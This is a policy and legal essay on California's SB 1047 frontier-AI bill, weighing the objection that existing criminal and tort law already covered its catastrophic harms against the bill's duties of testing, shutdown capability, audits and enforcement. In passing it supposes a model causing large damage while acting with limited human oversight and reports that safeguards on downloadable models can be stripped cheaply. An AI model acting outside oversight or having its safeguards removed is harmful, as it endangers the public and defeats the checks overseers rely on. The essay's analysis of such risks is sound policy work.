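# "Critical harms are already illegal": the redundancy objection to California's SB 1047

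## What SB 1047 required and what the law already covered

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required companies training the most expensive AI models to take precautions against a short list of catastrophic harms, including those from mass-casualty weapons and large cyberattacks. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Opponents, most explicitly the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), objected that the bill was unnecessary because existing law already prohibited those harms. Supporters replied that a ban on attacks applies to the attacker, while the bill would have placed duties on the developer before any attack. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what a developer would have had to do, who could have enforced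 those duties and when, and what prosecutors and injured people could already do under existing law.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on 2 April. The committee's analysis for that hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes a bill that was already aimed at "critical harms" and already covered sellers of computing power as well as developers. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, for which FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 votes in favour, and the Senate approved that version the next day. The bill went to the governor on 9 September (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it sorted models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

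### The final text

This section describes the bill as it reached the governor, after amendments in August softened several provisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power that cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that adapted someone else's model for less than that had no developer's duties. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the thresholds for operations, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

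The bill defined a critical harm as one of four things that a covered model, or a version derived from it, caused or "materially enabled":

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
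- loss on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm to which the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not materially contribute.

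A developer's duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded intruders. It also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. It had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how the tests allowed for later modification of the model, and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, and senior staff were responsible for carrying it out. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request.

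Before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

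Reasonable care means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The bill gave courts four factors for judging it, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of other developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk. A developer that faithfully followed a weak protocol could therefore still have been in breach.

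After a model's release, the bill required annual re-evaluation, an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026, each developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit. The bill protected employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection covered warnings about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the employer had broken no law, so legislators evidently thought a company could act dangerously while obeying the law.

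The Attorney General would have handled most enforcement, through civil suits. The bill contained no criminal penalties, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide favourable to the bill, points out. A developer could be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The Attorney General could seek an injunction without meeting that condition. If a developer never wrote a protocol, the Attorney General could have immediately asked a court to order it to write one, but would normally have had to wait for harm or imminent danger before seeking a fine.

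The bill's drafters plainly expected some overlap with other law. One clause made its duties "cumulative" with existing ones and preserved every existing right and remedy.

### What the criminal statutes reach

Opponents cited three sections of the federal criminal code, all covering conduct at the centre of the bill's list. Section 2332a of Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers weapons of mass destruction, which include toxic chemicals, biological agents, dangerous radiation and ordinary bombs. It applies to anyone who, without lawful authority, "uses, threatens, or attempts or conspires to use" such a weapon, if there is a link to interstate commerce or one of several other federal connections. The penalty is up to life imprisonment, or death if anyone dies. The offence doesn't require any casualties, let alone mass casualties, so in this respect the statute is much broader than SB 1047. Its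 main clause contains no word such as "knowingly", but this does not make accidents criminal, because nobody can attempt or conspire to use a weapon unintentionally, and federal courts ordinarily presume that Congress wanted proof of a guilty mind even when a criminal statute doesn't mention it.

Section 175, on biological weapons, applies at an earlier stage. It punishes anyone who knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers, acquires, retains or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or who knowingly assists a foreign state or an organisation to do so. A lesser offence covers knowing possession of an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

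Section 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, creates several offences. The main one for a destructive cyberattack is knowingly transmitting a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation. Two related offences cover reckless or even inadvertent damage, but only if the intruder intentionally accessed the machine without authorisation. The Act also lets some victims sue for compensation, but it expressly bars such suits over the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware.

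If a stranger misuses a developer's model, the developer has not itself used a weapon, kept a pathogen or broken into a computer, so it could be liable for these offences only through complicity. Section 2 of the same title punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime as if they had committed it. The Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that the helper must take an affirmative step to further the crime and must intend to facilitate it. Releasing a model might count as an affirmative step, but carelessness about who will use it does not amount to intent.

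A developer would be guilty in some circumstances. An engineer who learns that a particular customer is planning an attack on a water system, and keeps helping the customer refine the code, could be convicted. So could the company, because corporations are liable for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work and for the company's benefit. A firm that built and sold a model for the purpose of breaking into computers could also be convicted. General awareness that some users are malicious falls far short of either case. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case that drew on the criminal rules, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided and abetted a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the Islamic State used their services and doing too little to remove it. Section 842(p), which opponents did not rely on, comes closer to what a language model does,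 since it covers distributing information about making weapons of mass destruction. But it too requires either an intent that someone use the information for a violent crime or knowledge that the recipient plans to.

Criminal law can punish a careless company. California's manslaughter law covers gross negligence, and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started the Camp Fire. But a manslaughter charge is possible only after someone has died, and it requires a lack of care far worse than ordinary negligence. Prosecutors must also show that this lack of care caused the death, which would be in doubt if a murderer had independently decided to kill.

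The bill's third category, a model acting with little human oversight, fits existing criminal law worst. A model is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute it. If no human intended or recklessly risked what the model did, half a billion dollars of damage may not be a crime, which is presumably why the drafters had to write "if committed by a human".

### What negligence law reaches

Tort law, the civil law under which injured people sue for compensation, fits careless developers better, and the bill overlapped with it much more. The bill's own supporters accepted this. The *Section-By-Section Summary* says that developers are already liable under ordinary tort law for failing to take reasonable care, and claims only that the bill "provides more clarity". The relevant tort is negligence, which requires a plaintiff to prove four things.

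The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code sets a broad general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their failure to use ordinary care. Courts make exceptions on policy grounds, and they are more reluctant to find a duty when a third person's crime is the immediate cause of the injury.

The next element is breach, which means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss it would prevent and L is the size of that loss. Suppose a $200,000 test would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 million disaster. The expected loss is $500,000, so skipping the test is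 negligent. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, and for a new technology nobody knows P to within a factor of ten. Still, under the formula, a small chance of an enormous loss can justify expensive precautions.

When an attacker uses a developer's model to harm someone, causation is likely to be the hardest element to prove. The plaintiff must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the developer's breach. If the attacker could have found the same instructions in a library, the claim fails, much as the bill excluded publicly accessible information. The harm must also fall within the scope of the risk that made the developer's conduct careless. A third party's deliberate crime can relieve the developer of liability, but usually not if the developer should have foreseen that crime and guarded against it. A developer that ignored evidence that its model could help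 build weapons would have trouble arguing that a weapons attack was unforeseeable.

Last, there must be damage, usually bodily injury or property damage. Lost income alone generally does not qualify. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused negligence claims by businesses that lost trade but suffered no injury or property damage when a huge gas leak emptied the surrounding neighbourhood. Much of the cost of a cyberattack on infrastructure would be this kind of loss.

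Because negligence requires damage, no one can bring a negligence claim until someone has suffered damage, however reckless the release. Tort law still has an effect before then, because the duty of care exists from the start and a developer that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to be careful. Lawyers use the term "ex post liability" for punishment or compensation after harm has occurred. An ex ante duty requires precautions before any harm occurs, and a developer can breach it even if nothing has gone wrong. SB 1047's requirements for a protocol, tests and audits were all ex ante duties.

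States have since used existing law ex post against an AI developer. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

### A careless release and a stranger's attack

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model and releases it without testing whether users can get around its safeguards. Nobody at the company intends harm or knows of any plot. Six months later, a stranger gets around the safeguards, obtains precise instructions for attacking a regional power grid, and uses them. The attack kills people and causes $600 million in damage.

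Criminal law already applies to the stranger before the attack. Agreeing on the plan with an accomplice is conspiracy, and taking a substantial step towards carrying it out is an attempt, so police who learn of the plot in time can act before the power goes out. They can do nothing against the company, since it has committed no crime, and nobody can sue it for negligence because nobody has been hurt yet.

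Under SB 1047, the company would have been in breach from the day it released the model untested, and arguably from the start of training if its protocol had no proper testing procedure. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order the tests or halt the release. An employee could have reported the omission with legal protection, and an auditor should have recorded it. A fine would have been harder to get before anyone knew of the plot, because the state might have struggled to show an imminent risk. Enforcement would have depended on someone noticing the missing tests during those six months. The bill would have placed no duties on the stranger.

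Once the grid has failed, prosecutors can charge the stranger under section 1030 and probably with murder. Victims can also sue the stranger, though few attackers could pay $600 million. The company is still not guilty under section 1030, or of aiding and abetting, because it never intended to help with the attack. But the injured, the families of the dead and the owners of wrecked equipment can sue it for negligence. The company will argue that it owed them no duty and that the stranger's crime was the real cause. Shops and factories that only lost business will probably recover nothing.

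SB 1047 would have left those suits in place and let the Attorney General sue too, for damages and a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation. The bill also allowed punitive damages, but California's ordinary rule for them requires malice, oppression or fraud, and this company was only careless. The private plaintiffs might have gained most from the published protocol and audit report, which would have given them a record of what the company promised to test and what it left out. In an ordinary negligence case, they would have to get that information from the company through litigation.

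## The objection and Senator Wiener's answer, April to early August 2024

The redundancy objection grew out of a complaint about who should be responsible for harm. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, already opposed the bill when the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in April 2024. The Chamber objected that the bill regulated AI technology instead of its high-risk applications, and argued that liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every harmful use of a model. It also thought AI safety should be left to the federal government.

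CalChamber was criticising a stricter bill than the one Newsom vetoed. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify its decision under penalty of perjury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped this requirement in June, quoting CalChamber's point that a developer can't test a model without training it first. The complaint about responsibility did not depend on this requirement, and a16z soon made it too. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, gave its position in a published interview, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), in which he called for "zero liability at the model layer". He wanted lawmakers to pursue malicious users and spend more on defence, and he compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for accidents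 caused by drivers who had modified their cars.

Neither CalChamber nor Midha claimed that existing law was good enough. Midha's proposal would have narrowed existing law, under which a developer whose carelessness contributes to an injury can already face a negligence claim. But anyone who thinks only attackers should be held responsible for attacks will find the redundancy objection natural, since the criminal code already covers attackers.

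### Wiener's letter of 1 July

Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage start-ups, and a16z had both warned that the bill would expose developers to new liability. Wiener (2024) replied to them in a letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that people could already sue a developer in tort if its model contributed to harming them, however little the model had cost to train. He called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". He wrote that only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, only over a model that cost more than $100 million to train, and only if the developer had skipped its safety evaluation or failed to take steps against catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

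This comparison is misleading about developers' total liability. SB 1047 would have added a narrow liability to the broad one under tort law, so the developer of a covered model would have been open to all the same lawsuits as before, as well as suits by the state. Wiener was right, however, that the bill would have added no liability for start-ups that never came near its thresholds.

Wiener also gave a reason for the bill that is in tension with his reassurance about liability. The large labs had promised the White House that they would test their models, and the bill would make such promises law, so that they would survive changes of leadership and new competitive pressure. A company could legally abandon a voluntary commitment to test, but doing so under the bill would have been a violation. The two claims are compatible if "liability" means having to compensate victims, because the bill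 created several new duties for developers but few new ways for victims to recover money. Wiener would have had a better answer if he had drawn that distinction.

Wiener's statement that the state could sue only after a catastrophe was wrong. The bill text of 3 July, two days after his letter, let the Attorney General sue to enforce any provision. For violations from 2026 onwards, a court could impose penalties as large as those in the final bill, but these penalties did not depend on harm. The 20 June text, current when Wiener wrote, was the same in this respect. Under the July text, the state could have sought up to $15 million from the careless company in the earlier example during the six months before the attack on the power grid.

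Harm did matter for other remedies. A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if there was actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety, much the same condition that the final bill set for fines. Wiener may have been applying this condition to every remedy, although the Assembly committee's June summary had kept it separate from the penalty. Even this condition required far less than a catastrophe, since a single death would meet it. Brookings, in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), also read the bill, until its final amendments, as allowing the Attorney General to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

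The error matters because the bill's clearest addition to existing law was the power to penalise carelessness before anyone was hurt. Senator Wiener, the bill's author, denied that the bill contained this power when he was trying to reassure founders.

### Andreessen Horowitz's reply

Jaikumar Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, answered on 2 August in a fourteen-page letter. Most of it is about start-ups, perjury, vague definitions and open-source models, and only one paragraph makes the redundancy objection. In that paragraph, he called the bill unnecessary because existing laws "already criminalize serious harms", citing the federal statutes on weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and computer intrusion (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He argued that reinforcing those prohibitions by targeting AI "rather than penalizing bad conduct" would bring "little marginal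 benefit" and many problems.

The objection also supported a constitutional argument. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. If existing law already provided the protection SB 1047 was meant to provide, almost any burden would clearly exceed the bill's benefits. Ramaswamy described those benefits to California as "essentially nil".

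Laid out in steps, the argument for calling the bill unnecessary runs as follows:

1. Federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks.
2. These are the harms that SB 1047 aimed to prevent.
3. So the bill would bring little additional benefit.
4. The bill would impose large costs.
5. So its benefits would not justify its costs.

Ramaswamy claimed that existing law prohibited "many" of the risks. He was right about weapons and deliberate cyberattacks, where the acts are crimes. The bill's list also includes enormous damage that a model could cause without any human intending it, but he didn't claim that existing law covered every risk.

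People break laws, so the fact that an attack is illegal doesn't show how many attacks a developer's precautions would prevent. To conclude that the bill would bring little benefit, Ramaswamy needed a further premise, either that punishing attackers already prevents nearly all such attacks or that developers are already about as careful as the bill would have made them. He stated neither, and he cited no evidence on how well criminal penalties deter attacks or how carefully developers behave.

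### Is punishing attackers enough?

Both versions of the missing premise have some merit. Criminal penalties are severe, and police can act before an attack happens. An attacker also needs much more than a model. A biological attack, for example, takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the authorities may notice someone looking for any of these. Midha added that AI leaves the basic methods of attack unchanged, and wanted the government to give enforcement agencies better tools. On this view, a model is one of many inputs, and an attacker could often replace it with a different model or a textbook.

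The claim that developers are already careful is stronger, and the bill's supporters made much of the case for it. Wiener stressed that the large labs had already committed to the testing he wanted to require. The Assembly committee thought the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". Brookings argued that the bill largely clarified a duty of reasonable care that tort law already imposed. All of them were trying to show that the bill would be easy to comply with. But if the labs would have done the same things anyway, the bill would have changed very little.

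Deterrence is the weaker of the two. Threats of punishment work poorly on people who expect to die in the attack or who work for a hostile state. They also do nothing to limit how many people are able to attack. Suppose the law stops 99 of every 100 people who have both the wish and the means. If there are 100 such people, one gets through. If a carelessly released model raises their number to 1,000, ten get through under the same penalties. The figures are invented, but Midha conceded the relevant point, that AI may increase "the speed and scale" of attacks. A developer's precautions are meant to keep the number of capable attackers down.

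Federal law uses both methods for dangerous pathogens. Possessing anthrax bacteria for use as a weapon is a crime, and laboratories that hold them for research must also register with the government, keep them secure and put staff through background checks. Few people would call the laboratory rules redundant. a16z could fairly reply that anthrax is dangerous in itself, while a model is a general-purpose tool with mostly harmless uses. That may be a good reason to leave developers alone, but it depends on how dangerous models are and what precautions cost, not on what criminal statutes already prohibit.

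Developers' promises are some evidence that they would take care on their own, but weak evidence about a company that never made any or one that is falling behind and wants to release its next model quickly. The bill would have made a good deal of difference to a lab that broke its promises but little to one that kept them. Its benefit therefore depends largely on how often labs would otherwise have neglected safety, and neither Wiener nor a16z estimated this.

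### New burdens, little new benefit

Ramaswamy called the bill unnecessary, then argued in a separate section that it "creates new civil liability". He listed cybersecurity protections, a safety protocol, annual reviews and outside audits, as well as penalties and shutdown orders that he considered well beyond existing tort law. He did not mention that a court could order a shutdown only after harm had occurred or when danger was imminent. He also described regulation of technology at the developer level as "effectively non-existent", and noted that even strict product liability applies only once a company has sold or distributed a defective product.

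This doesn't contradict the redundancy objection outright, because a law can impose new duties that achieve little or nothing. But if the duties were new, a16z could not show that they were useless by pointing to criminal statutes that had never required developers to do any of these things. It needed reasons to think that the duties would fail.

Elsewhere in the letter, Ramaswamy pointed out that auditors had no standard benchmarks for AI safety, predicted that lawyers would pad the certifications with so many risks that they became uninformative, and warned that attackers could exploit a built-in shutdown mechanism. The point about benchmarks is serious, since an audit without an agreed standard may establish very little. But none of these arguments depends on cyberattacks already being illegal.

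Ramaswamy also overstated the burden on small companies, writing that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The July text defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one using more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Brookings likewise thought a16z had misread this definition. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm's summary of the July text, put the cost of training with 10^26 operations at about $100 million, which implies roughly $30 million for fine-tuning at the threshold. Ramaswamy was right that the July text set no dollar minimum for fine-tuning; legislators added one only in the final bill.

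### Whether contracts protect developers from strangers

Ramaswamy disputed Wiener's claim that developers already faced broad liability in tort. He wrote that most people use software under a contract with its developer, which in practice bars negligence claims for purely economic loss. He quoted *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), in which a homeowner sued his bank for carelessly handling his requests to modify his loans. The California Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim because the homeowner had lost only money and the dispute arose from his existing loan contracts. The court applied a form of the economic loss rule, which stops people from using negligence law to improve on a bargain they have already made.

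The rule would matter to a business that pays for access to a model and loses sales when the model malfunctions. It would not stop a lawsuit by someone injured by an attacker who used a model, because that person has suffered more than financial loss and has no contract with the developer. Nor would it stop the owner of a wrecked substation from suing. The obstacle for shops that only lose trade in a blackout is the *Gas Leak* decision, not *Sheen*. Mass casualties are central to the bill's definition of critical harm, so *Sheen* does not affect the most important claims. The bill's drafters evidently expected such claims, because the version before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April would have had a new state agency propose jury instructions for lawsuits by injured individuals.

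If Ramaswamy had been right about how little tort law applies to developers, the redundancy objection would be weaker. Criminal law would punish the attacker and contracts would protect the developer, but existing law would give the developer little reason to take care. Supporters of SB 1047 wanted the bill to fill that gap.

### The claim that the bill duplicated federal efforts

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, made a different redundancy argument on 22 August, when it urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), it called the requirements premature and warned that they would "duplicate the federal efforts". It didn't specify which efforts, but the main ones concerned developers, so this argument avoids the chief weakness of a16z's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training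 models with more than 10^26 operations to report to the Commerce Department, and the labs had made their testing commitments to the White House.

The overlap was still small. The executive order required companies to report on their tests and security, the commitments were voluntary, and neither obliged a developer to hold back a dangerous model. A president can also revoke an executive order without Congress, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025. The Chamber might have argued, much as CalChamber had in April, that Congress should impose these duties instead of California, but that would not show that existing law had made action unnecessary.

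### The pricing clause

The two sides swapped roles in a smaller dispute over pricing. The July text required companies that sold access to covered models or large computing clusters to publish uniform price schedules, and forbade "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in setting prices. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, wondered what the point was of banning things that are already illegal. Will Rinehart, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, quoted this remark and replied in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (2024) that the entire point of the clause was to create rate regulation, which he compared to decades of disputes over pricing in telecommunications.

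They were talking about different halves of the clause. A ban on "unlawful" discrimination prohibits nothing new, but a duty to publish a uniform price list adds a requirement, although "rate regulation" is a strong term for a clause that let companies choose their prices. Even the half that Mowshowitz found pointless would have had some effect, because a developer that broke it would have faced the bill's own penalties. Legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill.

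## The August 2024 amendments and the legal scholars' replies

On 15 August 2024 the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 with amendments to its standard of care and its penalties. Many of the amendments followed proposals that Anthropic (2024), an AI company the bill would have covered, had made in a July letter. They addressed several complaints about the bill's burden but strengthened the redundancy objection, because they moved the bill closer to ordinary negligence law and removed most of the state's power to fine a careless developer before anyone suffered harm.

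### Anthropic's case for deterrence

In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators adopted all its proposals. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to sue or penalise a developer for poor precautions before anyone was hurt. The company thought this might suit a mature industry, but not one still working out which precautions were effective. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own safety protocol, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company argued that a state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily demand the wrong things.

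Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead. A developer would have to write and publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. If a weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else carried out the attack. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a developer that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

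This is close to how negligence law already works, and Anthropic described the bill as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law". But Anthropic thought AI companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, so it wasn't making a16z's objection. It also rejected the idea that only the attacker should be held responsible for an attack. Courts rightly don't hold a laptop maker responsible when a terrorist uses one of its machines to plan an attack, because the maker can't realistically prevent it. Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train a model to refuse.

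That argument works best for models that stay on the developer's servers. Brookings noted that determined people could remove the safeguards from leading downloadable models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The developer of such a model has little control over misuse beyond deciding whether to release it.

### What the amendments changed

Earlier versions of the bill required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. The final bill instead required reasonable care, so a developer's central duty under it was now one the developer already owed under tort law. The earlier text expressly said that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, although opponents had often described it as a demand for proof of safety. Brookings thought the old standard was probably stricter than reasonable care but much less familiar to courts, and expected the change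 to bring more legal certainty and less rigour.

The amendments also borrowed from tort law on causation. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024) gives the example of an attacker who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible, as under ordinary tort law. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill.

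Legislators also dropped the penalty of perjury for false certifications, so the amended bill created no new criminal liability. Brookings expected this to make little practical difference, because prosecutors would have had to prove that a developer knew its statement was false, and they rarely bring such cases. But the change makes a16z's argument look odder, because a bill that created no crimes could hardly duplicate the criminal statutes a16z had cited. It could duplicate negligence law, but a16z had argued that negligence law gave little protection against developers.

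The change to fines mattered most. The July text allowed fines even when no harm had occurred, but the final text allowed them only after harm or when danger was imminent. This went further than Anthropic had asked, since its proposal would have let the state act immediately against a company that never published a protocol or lied about one.

In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but complained that the state could now use it only after something very bad had happened. He expected rich companies to easily overcome the reasonable care standard, and he thought some might take the risk and leave the consequences to their lawyers.

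Marcus was largely right about fines, although the harm could have been a single injury rather than a disaster. He overlooked injunctions, and so did Brookings, which wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Anthropic (2024) read the text more accurately in a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August. It thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but warned that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred.

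The amendments may even have made injunctions easier to get, because they removed the July text's requirement of harm or imminent danger before a court could order a developer to modify or shut down a model. Calvin thought the bar would still be high, because California courts normally require a threat of irreparable injury. But the courts are more lenient with public bodies. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a local government sought an injunction under an ordinance that specifically allowed one. The state's Supreme Court held that if the government will probably win such a case, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows otherwise. An Attorney General who found that a developer had run no tests would have had a good chance of getting an order, but it would have been much harder to persuade a judge that completed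 tests were inadequate.

### Which duties went beyond tort law

The table compares the main duties in the final bill with negligence law. "Restates" means developers already owed the duty, "sharpens" means the bill made a general duty more definite, and "adds" means tort law had no equivalent.

| Duty in the final bill | Relation to tort law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care over safeguards | Restates | The standard is the same |
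| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Restates | Releasing it would already be careless |
| Consider industry practice and official guidance | Restates | Courts already use both to judge whether a defendant was careful |
| Protect the model against theft and misuse | Sharpens | The bill named sophisticated attackers as a threat to plan for |
| Assess the model before release | Sharpens | A jury might expect an assessment, but the bill required one |
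| Re-evaluate safeguards every year | Sharpens | The bill set a timetable |
| Be able to shut the model down | Adds | No general rule requires this, though a jury might think it prudent |
| Write, follow and publish a protocol | Adds | Tort law requires care, not a document |
| Keep records that let others repeat the tests | Adds | Tort law sets no such rule on records |
| Make harm traceable to the model | Adds | Victims normally have to establish the link themselves |
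| Hire an auditor and file compliance statements | Adds | Tort law has no routine inspection |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Adds | Tort law requires no report to the state |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adds | This extends employment law, not tort law |

Even the duties that restated tort law would have changed something, because the Attorney General could have sought an injunction to enforce them before any injury.

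The traceability duty required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that others could reliably attribute a model's actions and any resulting critical harm to that model. This would have helped with a weakness in existing law that van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) identified in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. If an attacker steals someone's bank login with a model's help, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was.

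Private plaintiffs could also have benefited from the other new duties, although the bill gave them no right to sue over a violation. As van der Merwe and colleagues explained, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. This helps most when the statute is specific. A plaintiff could easily show that a developer never carried out the required assessment, but to show that it failed to take "reasonable care" under the bill, the plaintiff would have to prove negligence anyway. Either way, the plaintiff would have to show that the failure caused the injury.

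One clause of SB 1047 was redundant because it would have prohibited false or materially misleading statements about a protocol only when they were made "in a manner that violates" California's competition laws or another state law. California's unfair competition law already covered many such statements, although Anthropic had claimed that nothing prevented companies from misleading the public about their protocols, and had listed honesty about them among the bill's main benefits. Requiring companies to publish their protocols and audit reports would have been more useful, because it would have made false claims easier to spot.

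Anthropic made its own redundancy argument against the rules requiring cloud companies to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. It wanted the rules deleted, saying they duplicated "existing federal requirements", but legislators kept them. The Commerce Department had only proposed its version of the rules, in January 2024, and the proposal concerned foreign customers.

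### Whether clarifying the law would have helped

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), supporters pointed out that the reasonable care standard resembled existing law, but critics could reply that this made the bill unnecessary.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, answered that reply by telling Marcus that on liability the bill mostly clarified what was probably already true but not widely known. He said tort law cannot deter people who don't know that it applies to them. This is a good point about engineers and the founders of small companies, but a weaker one about the companies SB 1047 covered, because a firm that spends $100 million training a model can afford a lawyer.

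The lawyer's answer would have been less certain. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought developers could plausibly be liable for negligently enabling a stranger's attack, but they found little if any case law on general-purpose models. Some courts might hold that an attack was foreseeable, especially since AI companies warn of misuse. Others might protect developers, as some have protected gun manufacturers, because they consider such liability undesirable or hard to administer. Courts did not have to wait for legislation to allow negligence claims against AI developers, as an article in Lawfare pointed out in September 2024, but a developer deciding how much to spend on safety might have had to wait years to learn whether they would. SB 1047 would have shown courts that the legislature expected developers to guard against other people's misuse, at least where it could lead to a critical harm.

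The bill would have done less to settle how much care was enough. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024) that he had understood Anthropic to want a developer's liability to depend largely on whether its safety plan was weaker than its competitors'. In the final bill, the plan was only one factor among several. Ball feared that this would in practice mean strict liability, which applies however careful the developer has been. Marcus expected the same standard to be too weak and let careless companies escape liability. Since informed readers disagreed this much, the standard did not provide much clarity.

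Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, put more weight on enforcement. On 7 August, he had already signed *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) with three AI researchers. The letter disagreed with investors who called the bill unnecessary and "based on 'science fiction scenarios,'" arguing that the risks were real. That argument doesn't address the claim that existing law already covered them.

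Lessig came closer to addressing that claim on 30 August, although he was answering not a16z but members of Congress who had written to Wiener. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) called SB 1047 a "protocol bill". He wrote that tort law existed independently of the bill, but that the bill codified it "in important ways" and would mainly make companies do what they said they were already doing. He thought voluntary protocols were not enough because some people in the industry considered them inadequate and whistleblowers had revealed that some companies did not follow them.

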